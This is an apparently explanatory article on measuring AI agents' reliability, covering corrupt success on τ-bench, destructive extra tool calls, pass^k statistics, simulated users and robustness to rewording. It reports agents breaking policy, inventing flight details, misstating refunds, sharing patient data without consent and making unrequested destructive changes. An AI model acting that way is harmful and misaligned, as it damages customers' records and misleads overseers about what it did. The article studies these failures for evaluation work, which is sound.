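The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use, has a different safeguard against agents that pass by doing nothing. Each conversation contains several requests, and each request has a reference solution listing the tool calls that fulfil it. If the reference solution contains a call and the agent makes none, the agent fails. Only 3 of the 734 requests in the benchmark's basic set need no call.

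*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) effectively tested this rule by re-grading runs from the leaderboard. The benchmark's software couldn't find any tool calls in the output of one model, Phi-4-mini, so the agent was graded as if it had done nothing and scored zero in all four categories.

Other testers could do this deliberately, by running an agent that stops at once and publishing its score beside the others.

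### Right records, broken rules

The opposite problem occurs when an agent reaches the right end state but does something improper on the way. Cao and colleagues call this corrupt success. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench. They then used GPT-5 to judge the runs, with access to the policy, the correct answer and the whole transcript.

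A run counted as clean only if it passed the benchmark's own check and met six other conditions. The agent's actions had to follow the policy, and its statements about the policy had to be accurate. It had to report data as the tools returned them and claim only actions it had taken. It also had to respect the customer's stated wishes and answer their questions.

| Agent and domain | Passed the benchmark's check | Also met the six conditions | Passed in all four runs | Clean in all four runs |
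|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt by this standard. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the benchmark's check but lower once the conditions applied. The effect was larger on repeated runs, because a slip in any of the four runs fails the task.

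"Corrupt" is a strong word for some of the violations counted in these figures. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues read by hand, actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. Misstatements about policy or data made up 35% for GPT-5, 65% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 55% for Mistral-Large-3, which invented flight details and got refund sums wrong. Telling a customer the wrong refund amount is a real failure, but a different one from changing a booking without authority. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions treat every violation as equally serious.

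Their manual reading confirmed about 94% to 95% of the corrupt successes the judge reported. Some of the errors were quibbles over wording, such as "forfeited" where the policy had "non-refundable". This judge looks far more reliable than Advani's, perhaps because a list of specific rules is easier to apply than a general question about whether the agent succeeded. But the reading covered only cases the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 was also grading its own runs, and this check wouldn't have revealed whether it graded them too leniently.

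*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, shows the same pattern as τ-bench. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Across the whole test, the most common permission lapse was sharing a patient's information without consent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of completed outcomes, at 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of the runs it completed.

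### Extra calls that leave no trace

Kovalenko and Redchych looked for improper steps without using a language model as judge. The Berkeley leaderboard compares the visible state of its simulated services with a reference copy, and checks that the agent obtained the necessary results. Extra calls don't lower the grade, so an agent that deletes a file and then recreates it gets the same grade as one that never touched the file.

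Running each of the benchmark's 128 functions in the simulator and comparing the state before and after showed that 49 of them change something. Two people and two language models then labeled which of the 49 were destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act on the physical world. A function counted as destructive if any of the four labeled it so, and 24 functions met that standard.

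Their program replays each stored conversation one call at a time beside the reference solution. A run passes the stricter grade if it passes the leaderboard's check, makes no destructive call beyond those in the reference solution, and doesn't repeat a change that has a further effect the second time.

On the basic set, the leading model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, fell from 77.0% to 62.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0%, which put it in first place. The order of the 11 open models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two grades. End states alone were therefore good enough to rank the open models, but not to show how much unrequested damage each one did.

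The damage was worse when the function an agent needed wasn't available. Agents often used a different destructive function instead, and Llama-xLAM-2-8B lost 22 points in that category.

The number of unrequested calls depends heavily on which functions are counted as destructive. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it ranged from 70 under one annotator's list to 201 under the combined list, largely because of two file functions. Only the language models labeled overwriting a file as destructive, and only one of the human annotators labeled moving a file that way. The drop for Llama-xLAM-2-8B on the basic set stayed between 14.0 and 14.5 points under every list, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the counts.

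### Adding checks on the route

Benchmark designers have responded by grading parts of the transcript as well as the end state. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work with customer records, checks the final records, the reply, the order of actions, whether the agent took any forbidden actions, and whether it confirmed a person's identity before disclosing information. It multiplies the results of all these checks together, so a single forbidden action fails a run even if the final records are correct.

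*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives each task an explicit list of permitted changes. It counts any other change as damage, even if the run succeeded or the agent later reversed the change. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a method called Near-Miss, which tests whether an agent looked up the information that the policy requires before it changed a record. An agent that cancels a booking without checking the fare rules would fail this test, even if the rules allowed the cancellation.

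A program can apply most of these rules with the same result every time, but it can't easily tell whether an agent described a refund honestly. ThinkingBox leaves the reply unchecked in 477 of its tasks, and Li and colleagues classified only failed runs, so nobody knows how often agents on ThinkingBox make the right changes but misreport them. The results from τ-bench suggest that such misreporting could be common for some models.

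In the other 30 tasks, a language model also judges the reply. Li and colleagues chose these tasks when they built the benchmark, without considering how any model performed. Rabanser and colleagues use a judge that looks for broken rules in every run, and they weight each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. This avoids counting a clumsy phrase as heavily as a stolen refund, though someone has to choose the weights.

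False success may also be easier to prevent than to detect. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that design mechanical parts. When agents could declare a part finished without seeing measurements of its final shape, 22 of the 120 valid parts they called finished were wrong. In two setups where they had seen the measurements, 5 of 126 and 4 of 89 were wrong. A booking agent could similarly look up the reservation before telling the customer that it exists.

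A benchmark can reward an agent for asking permission only if its simulated customer can answer. The Berkeley leaderboard fixes the customer's lines in advance, so an agent that asks "Shall I delete it?" gets no reply and fails that part of the conversation. In the basic set, 322 of the 734 reference solutions include a destructive action, all without a request for permission first.

Kovalenko and Redchych added a customer who gives scripted answers and ran the tests again. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on average, while the scores of models that rarely asked anything did not change. Most of the questions were requests for missing details. Of the 712 conversations that called for a destructive action, no model completed more than six with permission for every such action.

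## Experiments that repeat the same task

To measure consistency, testers run the agent many times on the same task, with the same starting records and state check, and count how often it reaches the right end state. Re-grading instead keeps the runs fixed and changes the grader.

### Three scores from one set of runs

Suppose an agent attempts Bob's booking five times and succeeds in four. A tester can summarise such runs in three ways.

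The simplest score, pass@1, is the share of single runs that succeed, here 0.8. It measures how often a customer who asks once gets the right booking. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can test several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a program.

The third, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed it because a customer-service agent can't pick the best of several attempts. Each run changes a customer's records, so a wrong refund is a failure even if the next attempt would have succeeded.

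If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, then for one task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)^k

pass^k = θ^k

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls on any task that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If the agent passes a task with probability θ = 0.8 on each trial, pass@5 is 0.9997 and pass^5 is 0.33. A benchmark's score on either metric is the average over its tasks.

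### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

The tester doesn't know θ, only that c of n runs succeeded. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by taking every possible selection of k runs from the n and finding the share in which all k succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Bob's five runs contain ten pairs, and six of them contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. For pass@k, the tester finds the share of selections of k runs that contain only failures and subtracts it from 1. Both estimates are unbiased, so each would average out to the true value over many repetitions of the whole experiment.

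A simpler method, the plug-in estimate, treats the observed success rate as if it were the true one:

(c / n)^k

For Bob's task, this gives 0.64 at k = 2, close to the unbiased estimate. At k = 5, it gives 0.33, while the unbiased estimate is 0 because one of the five runs failed.

On average the plug-in estimate is too high. Take a task with a true success rate of 0.9, and let n and k both be 20. The true pass^20 is 0.9^20, or 0.12. In 12% of experiments all twenty runs succeed and the plug-in gives 1. In another 27%, nineteen succeed and it gives 0.36. In 29%, eighteen succeed and it gives 0.12. Weighting each value by how often it occurs gives

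0.122 × 1 + 0.270 × 0.358 + 0.285 × 0.122 + … ≈ 0.26

which is more than twice the true value. The curve of x^20 is very steep near 1, so a lucky run of successes raises the estimate by more than an unlucky one lowers it.

The unbiased estimate also has a weakness. It is zero whenever there are fewer than k successes, so with twenty runs and k = 20, a task passed nineteen times scores the same as one never passed. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate for their ThinkingBox tasks because it still separates models on tasks they rarely pass. Running each task forty times would ease both problems but cost twice as much.

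### What has to stay the same

Repeating a run is a fair test only if the agent faces the same situation each time, so the ThinkingBox harness resets the records and isolates every run. Runs that happen at the same time need isolation too. AA-500 has ten seats left, so if twenty copies of an agent tried to book from one shared list, at least ten would fail even if they made no mistakes.

Bob's request contains everything the agent needs, but in many business tasks the agent has to ask the customer for missing information. Testers therefore have a second language model play the customer, and this simulated user also has to stay the same each time the task is repeated.

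In ThinkingBox, GPT-5.4-mini always plays the user, with the same instructions and an identical opening message in every run. It then writes up to ten replies based on a short list of facts and the visible conversation. For Taylor Brooks, a shopper who wants a paid membership, the list contains a name, an email address and the reason for upgrading. The instructions tell the model to copy names and numbers exactly, answer only what the agent asked, and reply "I don't know" if it has nothing to offer.

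A simulated customer given the same instructions can still reply differently in each run. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.3 for the customer and 1.0 for the agent. Their twenty runs therefore vary in the customer's phrasing as well as in the agent's behaviour. Yao and colleagues set the agent to 0 and the customer to 1.0, so the customer was probably the larger source of variation in their test. The pass^k scores in the two studies therefore reflect different mixtures of the agent's randomness and its sensitivity to wording. A company might well want to measure this mixture, since its customers vary too, but a drop in pass^k can't be attributed purely to the agent's inconsistency.

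### An audit of the simulated user

A simulated user that invents an order number can ruin a run that the agent was handling well. Li and colleagues looked for such inventions in 19,390 simulated-user replies from 9,157 conversations with 15 agents. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, separately judged whether each reply contradicted the user's facts or the earlier conversation, or made an important claim that neither supported. When the judges disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds.

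The judges marked 6.33% of the replies as unsupported, and 9.77% of the conversations contained at least one such reply. Two people reviewed 120 replies without seeing the judges' labels. Both agreed with the judges on all 60 replies the judges had cleared. Of the 60 the judges had marked as unsupported, one reviewer confirmed 32 and the other 30. If about half of the flags are wrong, the judges correctly flagged roughly 3% of replies, though a sample of 60 cleared replies can't rule out that they also missed some.

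The user's errors don't seem to be spread evenly across agents, which makes an average of 3% less tolerable. The judges flagged 0.39% of the user's replies to Qwen3.6-27B, 1.71% to Claude Opus 5, 10.35% to GPT-5.4 and 23.88% to GPT-5.2. The human review was too small to check these figures for each agent. Still, a gap this wide suggests that an agent's style of questioning affects how often the user makes things up, perhaps because some agents press for details that aren't on the list. Some agents may therefore fail runs because the user gives them less reliable answers, but the audit didn't measure how many.

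The simulated customer is also easier to serve than many real ones because it never misremembers a date, changes its mind or loses patience. Li and colleagues add that it belongs to the same model family as one of the agents, so they can't rule out that the two models' styles of interaction affected the results.

### Errors that aren't the agent's

Sometimes a run ends because the model provider's server fails or the harness breaks. The tester can count such a run as a failure, or discard it and repeat the task. Li and colleagues retry a request up to five times after certain temporary server errors, and count the run as failed if the request still fails.

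Whether technical errors count as failures affects pass^k far more than pass@1. Of the 9,157 audited conversations, 63 (about 0.7%) ended in a technical error. If errors occurred at that rate on every task, an otherwise perfect agent would score 99.3% on pass@1 but only about 87% on pass^20. Counting errors as failures is reasonable if the score is meant to describe the service a customer gets. It is less fair for comparing models, since one provider may have had temporary technical problems during testing. Publishing the number of errors for each model would let readers calculate the scores both ways.

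Repeating a task is also less useful if the replies aren't newly generated. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues gave models five attempts at each of 164 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.6 returned five character-for-character identical programs on 122 of them, whereas the OpenAI models did so on between 0 and 16. Li and colleagues couldn't confirm the settings behind the Claude requests and advise caution. If a service resent a stored reply, one success would be counted five times. On the ThinkingBox tasks, the same model had mixed results on 215 of the 507, so the service wasn't just resending stored replies there.

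### From τ-bench to ThinkingBox

τ-bench reported the first pass^k results in 2024. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded in 61.2% of single runs on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail was below 25%. These results are now dated, but they showed that an agent could pass most of its runs while completing only a minority of tasks reliably.

ThinkingBox repeats tasks on a larger scale. Its 507 tasks cover a shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models twenty times on every task, or 10,140 runs per model. The models generally used a medium reasoning setting and a limit on the length of each reply, so some might do better with a higher setting or limit.

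The table gives each model's published pass@1 and pass^20, then the number of tasks it passed on every run, on only some runs, and on no runs.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass^20 as published (%) | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50 | 47.53 | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36 | 30.62 | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91 | 22.00 | 82 | 358 | 67 |
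| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19 | 25.36 | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31 | 46.89 | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37 | 17.60 | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70 | 10.93 | 38 | 415 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28 | 11.75 | 44 | 386 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.26 | 6.01 | 18 | 411 | 78 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66 | 4.60 | 16 | 411 | 80 |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.19 | 4.75 | 14 | 340 | 153 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.94 | 3.83 | 12 | 386 | 109 |
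| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09 | 15.53 | 70 | 215 | 222 |
| o3-pro | 19.31 | 1.25 | 4 | 308 | 195 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.38 | 0.72 | 0 | 233 | 274 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.65 | 0.00 | 0 | 148 | 359 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.66 | 0.00 | 0 | 129 | 378 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0 | 3 | 504 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score within a point of each other on single runs, but Astra has more than three times as many tasks that it completes on every run. Kimi-K3 passed more tasks at least once than any other model, and there were only 31 that it never passed. A company that could check each attempt and discard the bad ones might prefer Kimi-K3, but one that lets the agent act on live records would do better with Astra, because it is easier to predict which tasks Astra will complete.

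### Why 66.5% doesn't become almost zero

Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks twenty times in a row. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, its pass^20 would have been 0.665^20, or about 0.0003, and it would have been expected to pass none of them twenty times in a row.

This happens because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty for this model. It always passed 241, never passed 106, and succeeded in about 60% of runs on the remaining 160. The 66.5% is an average over these groups, and few individual tasks need have a success rate near it. Raising that average to the twentieth power gives almost zero, but raising each task's own rate to the twentieth power and then averaging gives nearly a half, because tasks with a rate of 1 keep their full value.

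Part of the spread comes from the type of business. Opus 5 succeeded in 80.71% of retail runs but only 49.95% of travel runs. GPT-5.4, which has almost the same overall average, succeeded in 68.12% of travel runs.

The chance that Opus 5 handles all twenty requests correctly is about 0.0003 (0.03%) if twenty customers each bring a randomly chosen request, and 47.53% if one randomly chosen request comes in twenty times. An agent with a high pass^k can therefore still make mistakes on any given day, but they keep falling on the same tasks, which a company can find by testing and then pass to human staff.

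An agent that passes a task in all twenty runs may still fail it later. With a true success rate of 86% on the task, it would pass all twenty about one time in twenty. Some of the 241 tasks will probably fail eventually.

### Two estimators in one column

Li and colleagues state that their pass^20 column uses the plug-in estimate. Its values should therefore be higher than the share of tasks passed in all twenty runs, since tasks passed eighteen or nineteen times also add to the estimate. It is higher for 14 of the 18 models. Three of the other four are the weakest models, which score zero on both measures.

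Opus 5 is the exception. Its 47.53%, which is 241 divided by 507, is almost certainly the unbiased estimate. A single task with 19 successes would have raised the plug-in estimate to about 47.6%. The plug-in estimate would be 47.53% only if none of the model's 160 mixed tasks had more than 14 successes, which is very unlikely because they averaged 12.

The published column therefore understates Opus 5's lead. Counting only the tasks each model passed every time makes the scores comparable. Opus 5 gets 47.5%, GPT-6 Astra 45.6%, GPT-5.4 25.2% and Kimi-K3 13.4%. The overall pattern holds, although Kimi-K3 drops just behind Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeds far less often on single runs.

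### Resampling whole tasks

Treating each model's 10,140 runs as independent would overstate the precision of its score. For Opus 5, it would give a 95% confidence interval of about 65.6% to 67.4%, while Li and colleagues report 62.78% to 70.20%, which is about four times as wide.

Their interval is the right width because twenty runs of one task are not twenty independent measurements of an agent's ability. If the agent has misunderstood a refund rule, it will tend to fail all twenty. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated workplace software, the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.48, where 0 would mean that one run's result doesn't help predict another's.

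The remedy is to resample tasks instead of runs, a method called the cluster bootstrap. In *ClawsBench* it works as follows:

1. Work out the agent's success rate on each task.
2. Draw tasks at random from the benchmark until there are as many as before, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
3. Average the success rates of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

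A formula from Li and colleagues explains why more runs can't do the work of more tasks. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + average of θ(1 − θ)/N) / M

where τ² measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks. Extra runs shrink only the second term. For Opus 5, that term accounts for at most about 2% of the total, so doubling the number of runs would barely narrow the interval. Doubling the number of tasks would cut its width by nearly a third.

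Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close to separate on pass@1, but their pass^20 intervals are far apart, at 43.21% to 51.84% for Opus 5 and 26.71% to 34.52% for GPT-5.4. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra differ on pass@1, but their pass^20 intervals overlap.

Smaller benchmarks can't support such fine distinctions. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a rerun of an unchanged setup on τ²-bench's retail tasks three days later. The average was the same, but the interval around the difference ran from −6.98 to +7.27 points. An improvement of three or four points on those tasks could easily be noise.

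The bootstrap treats the benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a larger set. Li and colleagues don't claim that their 507 tasks represent business work in general, so the intervals show how much a score might change with other tasks of the same sort, but not how it would change with a particular company's customers.

### Consistency apart from ability

To measure consistency separately from ability, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files to find an answer. The second, τ-bench's airline domain, had 26 tasks left after 24 with errors were removed. Only the airline tasks change stored records.

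Their outcome consistency score starts from the success rate p on each task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

and the score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

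Two agents can each succeed in half of their runs in different ways. Agent A always passes the same half of its tasks and always fails the others, while Agent B passes each task in half of its attempts.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@5 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| pass^5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

Agent A scores higher on both pass^5 and outcome consistency, but only outcome consistency raises its score for tasks it always fails. MiniMax-M2.5 would score close to 1 for outcome consistency on the ThinkingBox tasks because it fails almost all of them. The score is therefore misleading unless it is reported with a success rate.

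It also shares the plug-in's bias. Five runs of a task with a true success rate of one half can't split evenly between success and failure, so Agent B would score about 0.2 on average in a real experiment. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs therefore aren't directly comparable. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier draft contained a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation, so anyone reusing the measure should use the formula from the conference version.

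### Do bigger models behave less consistently?

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer models didn't reliably do better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to use a similar mix of actions in each run but in a different order, which suggests unstable planning more than poor tool choice. Removing the faulty airline tasks raised accuracy but didn't reliably raise consistency, which is expected because the consistency score counts repeated failure as consistent.

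Surprisingly, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model varies more between runs because it has more ways to solve a problem. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a web summary of the study, goes further and concludes that scaling alone won't solve the reliability problem.

The outcome score is weak support for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. A small model that fails most tasks every time gets a high score, and a better model that occasionally passes some of those tasks gets a lower one, so part of the pattern could come from the formula. Comparing models only on tasks that each can pass at least once would be fairer. The ThinkingBox results don't settle the question either, because the makers of the leading models don't publish their sizes. Size didn't hurt among the models with published sizes,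 where the huge Kimi-K3 passed 68 tasks every time and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B passed 38.

The temperature setting also limits the result. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could, but reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act, don't offer the setting and kept their defaults. So differences between reasoning models and the others may partly reflect the settings. Companies may also prefer a higher temperature because it makes an agent more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may overstate how reliable such an agent is.

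Repetition can be scored on answers as well as on records. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts. The best model reached 92.4% when it had to succeed consistently across closely related versions of a question.

### Training on the state check

A state check that grades an agent can also be used to train it. Li and colleagues used the check's result as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

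In Li and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen3.8-27B attempted each training task eight times. The training method compares the eight attempts and shifts the model towards the successful ones. When all eight pass or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the harness replaced those groups with others. The researchers had also chosen the 187 training tasks to be neither impossible nor trivial for the model. The training therefore concentrated on tasks where the model was inconsistent, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others.

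After 50 training steps, the model's pass@1 on the 507 benchmark tasks, none of which it had trained on, rose from 51.70% to 60.78%. The number of tasks it passed in all twenty runs rose from 38 to 107, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kundu and Milletari had seen the original model make an unapproved hotel-room change in most of its attempts. The trained model left the booking and the payments unchanged in all twenty.

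This is the best evidence so far that direct training can improve consistency on stateful tasks. But it comes from a single training run, and the model was trained and tested in the same harness. Nobody has yet shown that the gain carries over to a company with different tools and rules. Training on the end state also can't teach an agent to describe its work honestly, because on most tasks the reward doesn't depend on what the agent tells the customer.

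### What dependable runs cost

Li and colleagues estimated the cost of their test from the amount of text each model processed and the lowest eligible market prices on 20 September 2026. They divided each model's total estimated cost by its number of successful runs and, separately, by the number of tasks it passed in all twenty runs.

| Model | Cost per successful run | Test cost per task passed in all 20 runs |
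|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $0.177 | $24.36 |
| Kimi-K3 | $0.242 | $20.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.475 | $13.30 |

Qwen3.8-27B looks cheap per success but expensive per dependable task. GPT-6 Astra is the eighth cheapest of the 18 models per success and the second cheapest per dependable task. The right-hand column divides the cost of the whole test, including failures, by the number of tasks the model completed in every run. It therefore isn't the price of getting one task done reliably, and it would change if the testers ran each task ten times instead of twenty.

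The estimates leave out the cost of mistakes, which for most companies would be much larger than these sums. A run of Opus 5 cost about 32 cents, and a run of GPT-5.4 about 9 cents. One unapproved refund on a $1,450 hotel booking could cancel the savings from thousands of runs with the cheaper model.

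## Experiments that reword the task or rename its tools

To measure robustness, testers change the request or the tools, start from the same records, and check whether the agent still reaches the right end state. Repeating a customer's request word for word can't show how the agent will handle a customer who phrases it differently. The test is fair only if the change leaves the task itself the same, which can be hard to guarantee.

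### Relations instead of answers

Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs on related inputs instead of checking each output against a known answer. For example, adding the condition "direct flights only" to a flight search should never make new flights appear. If it does, the search has a bug. Gupta notes that testers of self-driving software use the same method when they rotate or blur a camera image.

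A program can satisfy such a relation and still be wrong. A search that always returns nothing passes the test above, and an agent that never books anything leaves the same records no matter how the customer words the request. Testers can avoid this problem by grading every version of a request with the original task's state check.

Gupta's action metamorphic relation is a pair (φ, ψ). With D for the set of task descriptions and S for the set of states,

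φ: D → D

ψ: S → S

The first map, φ, turns one description into another. The second, ψ, turns the end state expected for the old description into the one expected for the new. If φ replaces "the cheapest flight" with "the flight with the lowest fare", ψ changes nothing. If φ replaces "Bob" with "Alice", ψ must change the name on the expected reservation to Alice. Relations like this second one would expose an agent that books for Bob no matter who asks, but Gupta's list contains only changes that should leave the end state the same.

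Comparing the agent's replies would be a poor substitute for comparing end states. "Bob is booked on AA-500" and "All done, he's flying at the lowest fare" describe the same reservation in different words, while "Bob is booked on AA-500" and "Bob is booked on BA-200" have nearly the same wording but describe different reservations.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) has to compare the text of responses because its tasks, such as summarising IT support cases, don't change any records. For most tasks, GPT-4.1 judged whether two responses differed in meaning and, if so, whether they also differed in quality. The score falls as the share of pairs that differ in both rises.

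Across 11 models, the average score was only 94.3 out of 100 when the two prompts were identical. It was 85.5 after small edits to spelling, punctuation or tone, and 76.3 after parts of the prompt changed places. Identical prompts therefore lost more than a third as many points as prompts with small edits. The score also falls when a summary gets better, because it penalizes any change in quality.

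State checks solve the second problem but not the first. An agent that fails one run in five will fail some reworded runs by chance, so the tester also needs to run the original request repeatedly for comparison.

### When the correct end state stays the same

Gupta lists and briefly describes nine types of change. Whether a particular change is valid depends on the wording, the tools and the records. The table applies each type to Bob's request and adds the condition the change must meet to be valid.

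| Type of change | Example | The correct end state stays the same if |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "lowest-priced" for "cheapest" | the new word picks out the same flight |
| Paraphrase | "Bob has to be in Paris on 5 January 2026. Get him the lowest fare from London that day." | every condition survives and no new one appears |
| Voice | "The cheapest flight should be booked for Bob" | it is still clear who travels and that the agent should act |
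| Reordering | the date first, then the cities | the order carries no meaning |
| Splitting or merging | "Find the cheapest flight. Then book it for Bob." | the parts add up to the same request, and the agent has them all before it changes anything |
| Distractor | "He's vegetarian, by the way" | no tool or company rule makes the extra fact relevant |
| Correction | "on the 6th, sorry, the 5th" | the final version matches the original and arrives before the agent books |
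| Date format | "5 January 2026" | the new date has only one reading |
| Relative time | "tomorrow" | the agent knows that today is 4 January 2026 |

Mentioning Bob's diet in the task leaves the correct end state unchanged only if the booking tool has no meal field. If it has one, a good agent would fill it in, and the run would fail when compared with the old golden state. Reformatting a date can also change the task, since "05/01/2026" means 5 January in London and 1 May in New York.

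Replacing "cheapest" with "affordable" makes the rewording invalid, because Bob may well be able to afford BA-200 at 500, and a careful agent might ask about his budget before booking. A check for AA-500 would fail an agent that booked BA-200 or stopped to ask. Many agents would choose AA-500 anyway, so the average score might barely change and the bad rewording could go unnoticed.

### Checking equivalence before the test

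One safeguard is to allow only tightly controlled changes. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses synonyms and grammatical changes chosen so that the new sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the old one. Sentences reworded this way lack the messiness of real requests, but their meaning is more certain.

For freer rewordings, a tester can ask someone who hasn't seen the original to write down what the new request requires. If those conditions match the original's, the tester can apply them to the starting records. For Bob's task, only AA-500 should meet them. A rewording that used "affordable" would fail at this step, before any agent attempted the task.

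*perturber* (2026) describes a software service that offers 68 named text changes and tests how well each one preserves meaning. The test exposed two defects in the service's code. A shared set of changes would make studies easier to compare, because research groups write their own versions of "add typos" or "paraphrase", and small differences between these versions affect the scores.

Programs can check changes to tools more rigorously. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) translated each task's reference solution into calls to the changed tools and ran those calls. They accepted a set of tools only if it carried out the same underlying actions and led to the same states. About 50,000 of these checks found three programming errors before the researchers tested any model.

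Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve all the information in its paraphrases, but the only filter they describe removed leftover formatting and versions shorter than ten characters. In one of their examples, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paraphrase mentions France and names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

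In another of their examples, a traveller "would like" to leave after 11 AM, and the paraphrase rules out anything earlier. If the only economy flight left at 10 AM, the agent could offer it under the original wording but not under the paraphrase. This example uses a different paraphrasing style from their main results, but it shows how easily paraphrasing can turn a preference into a requirement.

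### What ε measures

Gupta's perturbation level, ε, summarises how heavily a tester has altered a request. The definition adds up weights for the types of change applied:

ε = Σ wᵢ · 1[relation i applied]

The term in brackets is 1 if the tester used that type of change and 0 otherwise. The paper doesn't give the weights, and it describes the levels in two different ways.

| Level | In the definition | In the experiments |
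|---|---|---|
| 0 | original wording | original wording |
| 0.1 | synonyms | synonyms, date formats, reordering |
| 0.2 | also reordering and distractors | also distractors, corrections and paraphrases |
| 0.3 | also paraphrases and corrections | not run |

The requests Gupta tested at 0.2 could therefore contain paraphrases and corrections, which the definition includes only at 0.3. Neither recipe mentions voice, splitting or relative time.

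ε is best read as the name of a recipe. A request at 0.2 isn't twice as far from the original as one at 0.1, in words changed or in difficulty. One synonym and five synonyms give the same value, because the formula records only whether the tester used synonyms at all. The order of the levels isn't a reliable guide to difficulty either. In *Brittlebench* (2026), which tested models on multiple-choice questions, changes to surface form, such as typos, did the most damage, though most people would call them light. And since each level adds several changes at once, a drop between levels doesn't reveal which of them caused it.

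### How much wording matters

Rabanser and colleagues made five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried customer, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, they also told the simulated customer to keep up the style for the rest of the conversation. They cap their robustness score at 1:

R = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before, 1)

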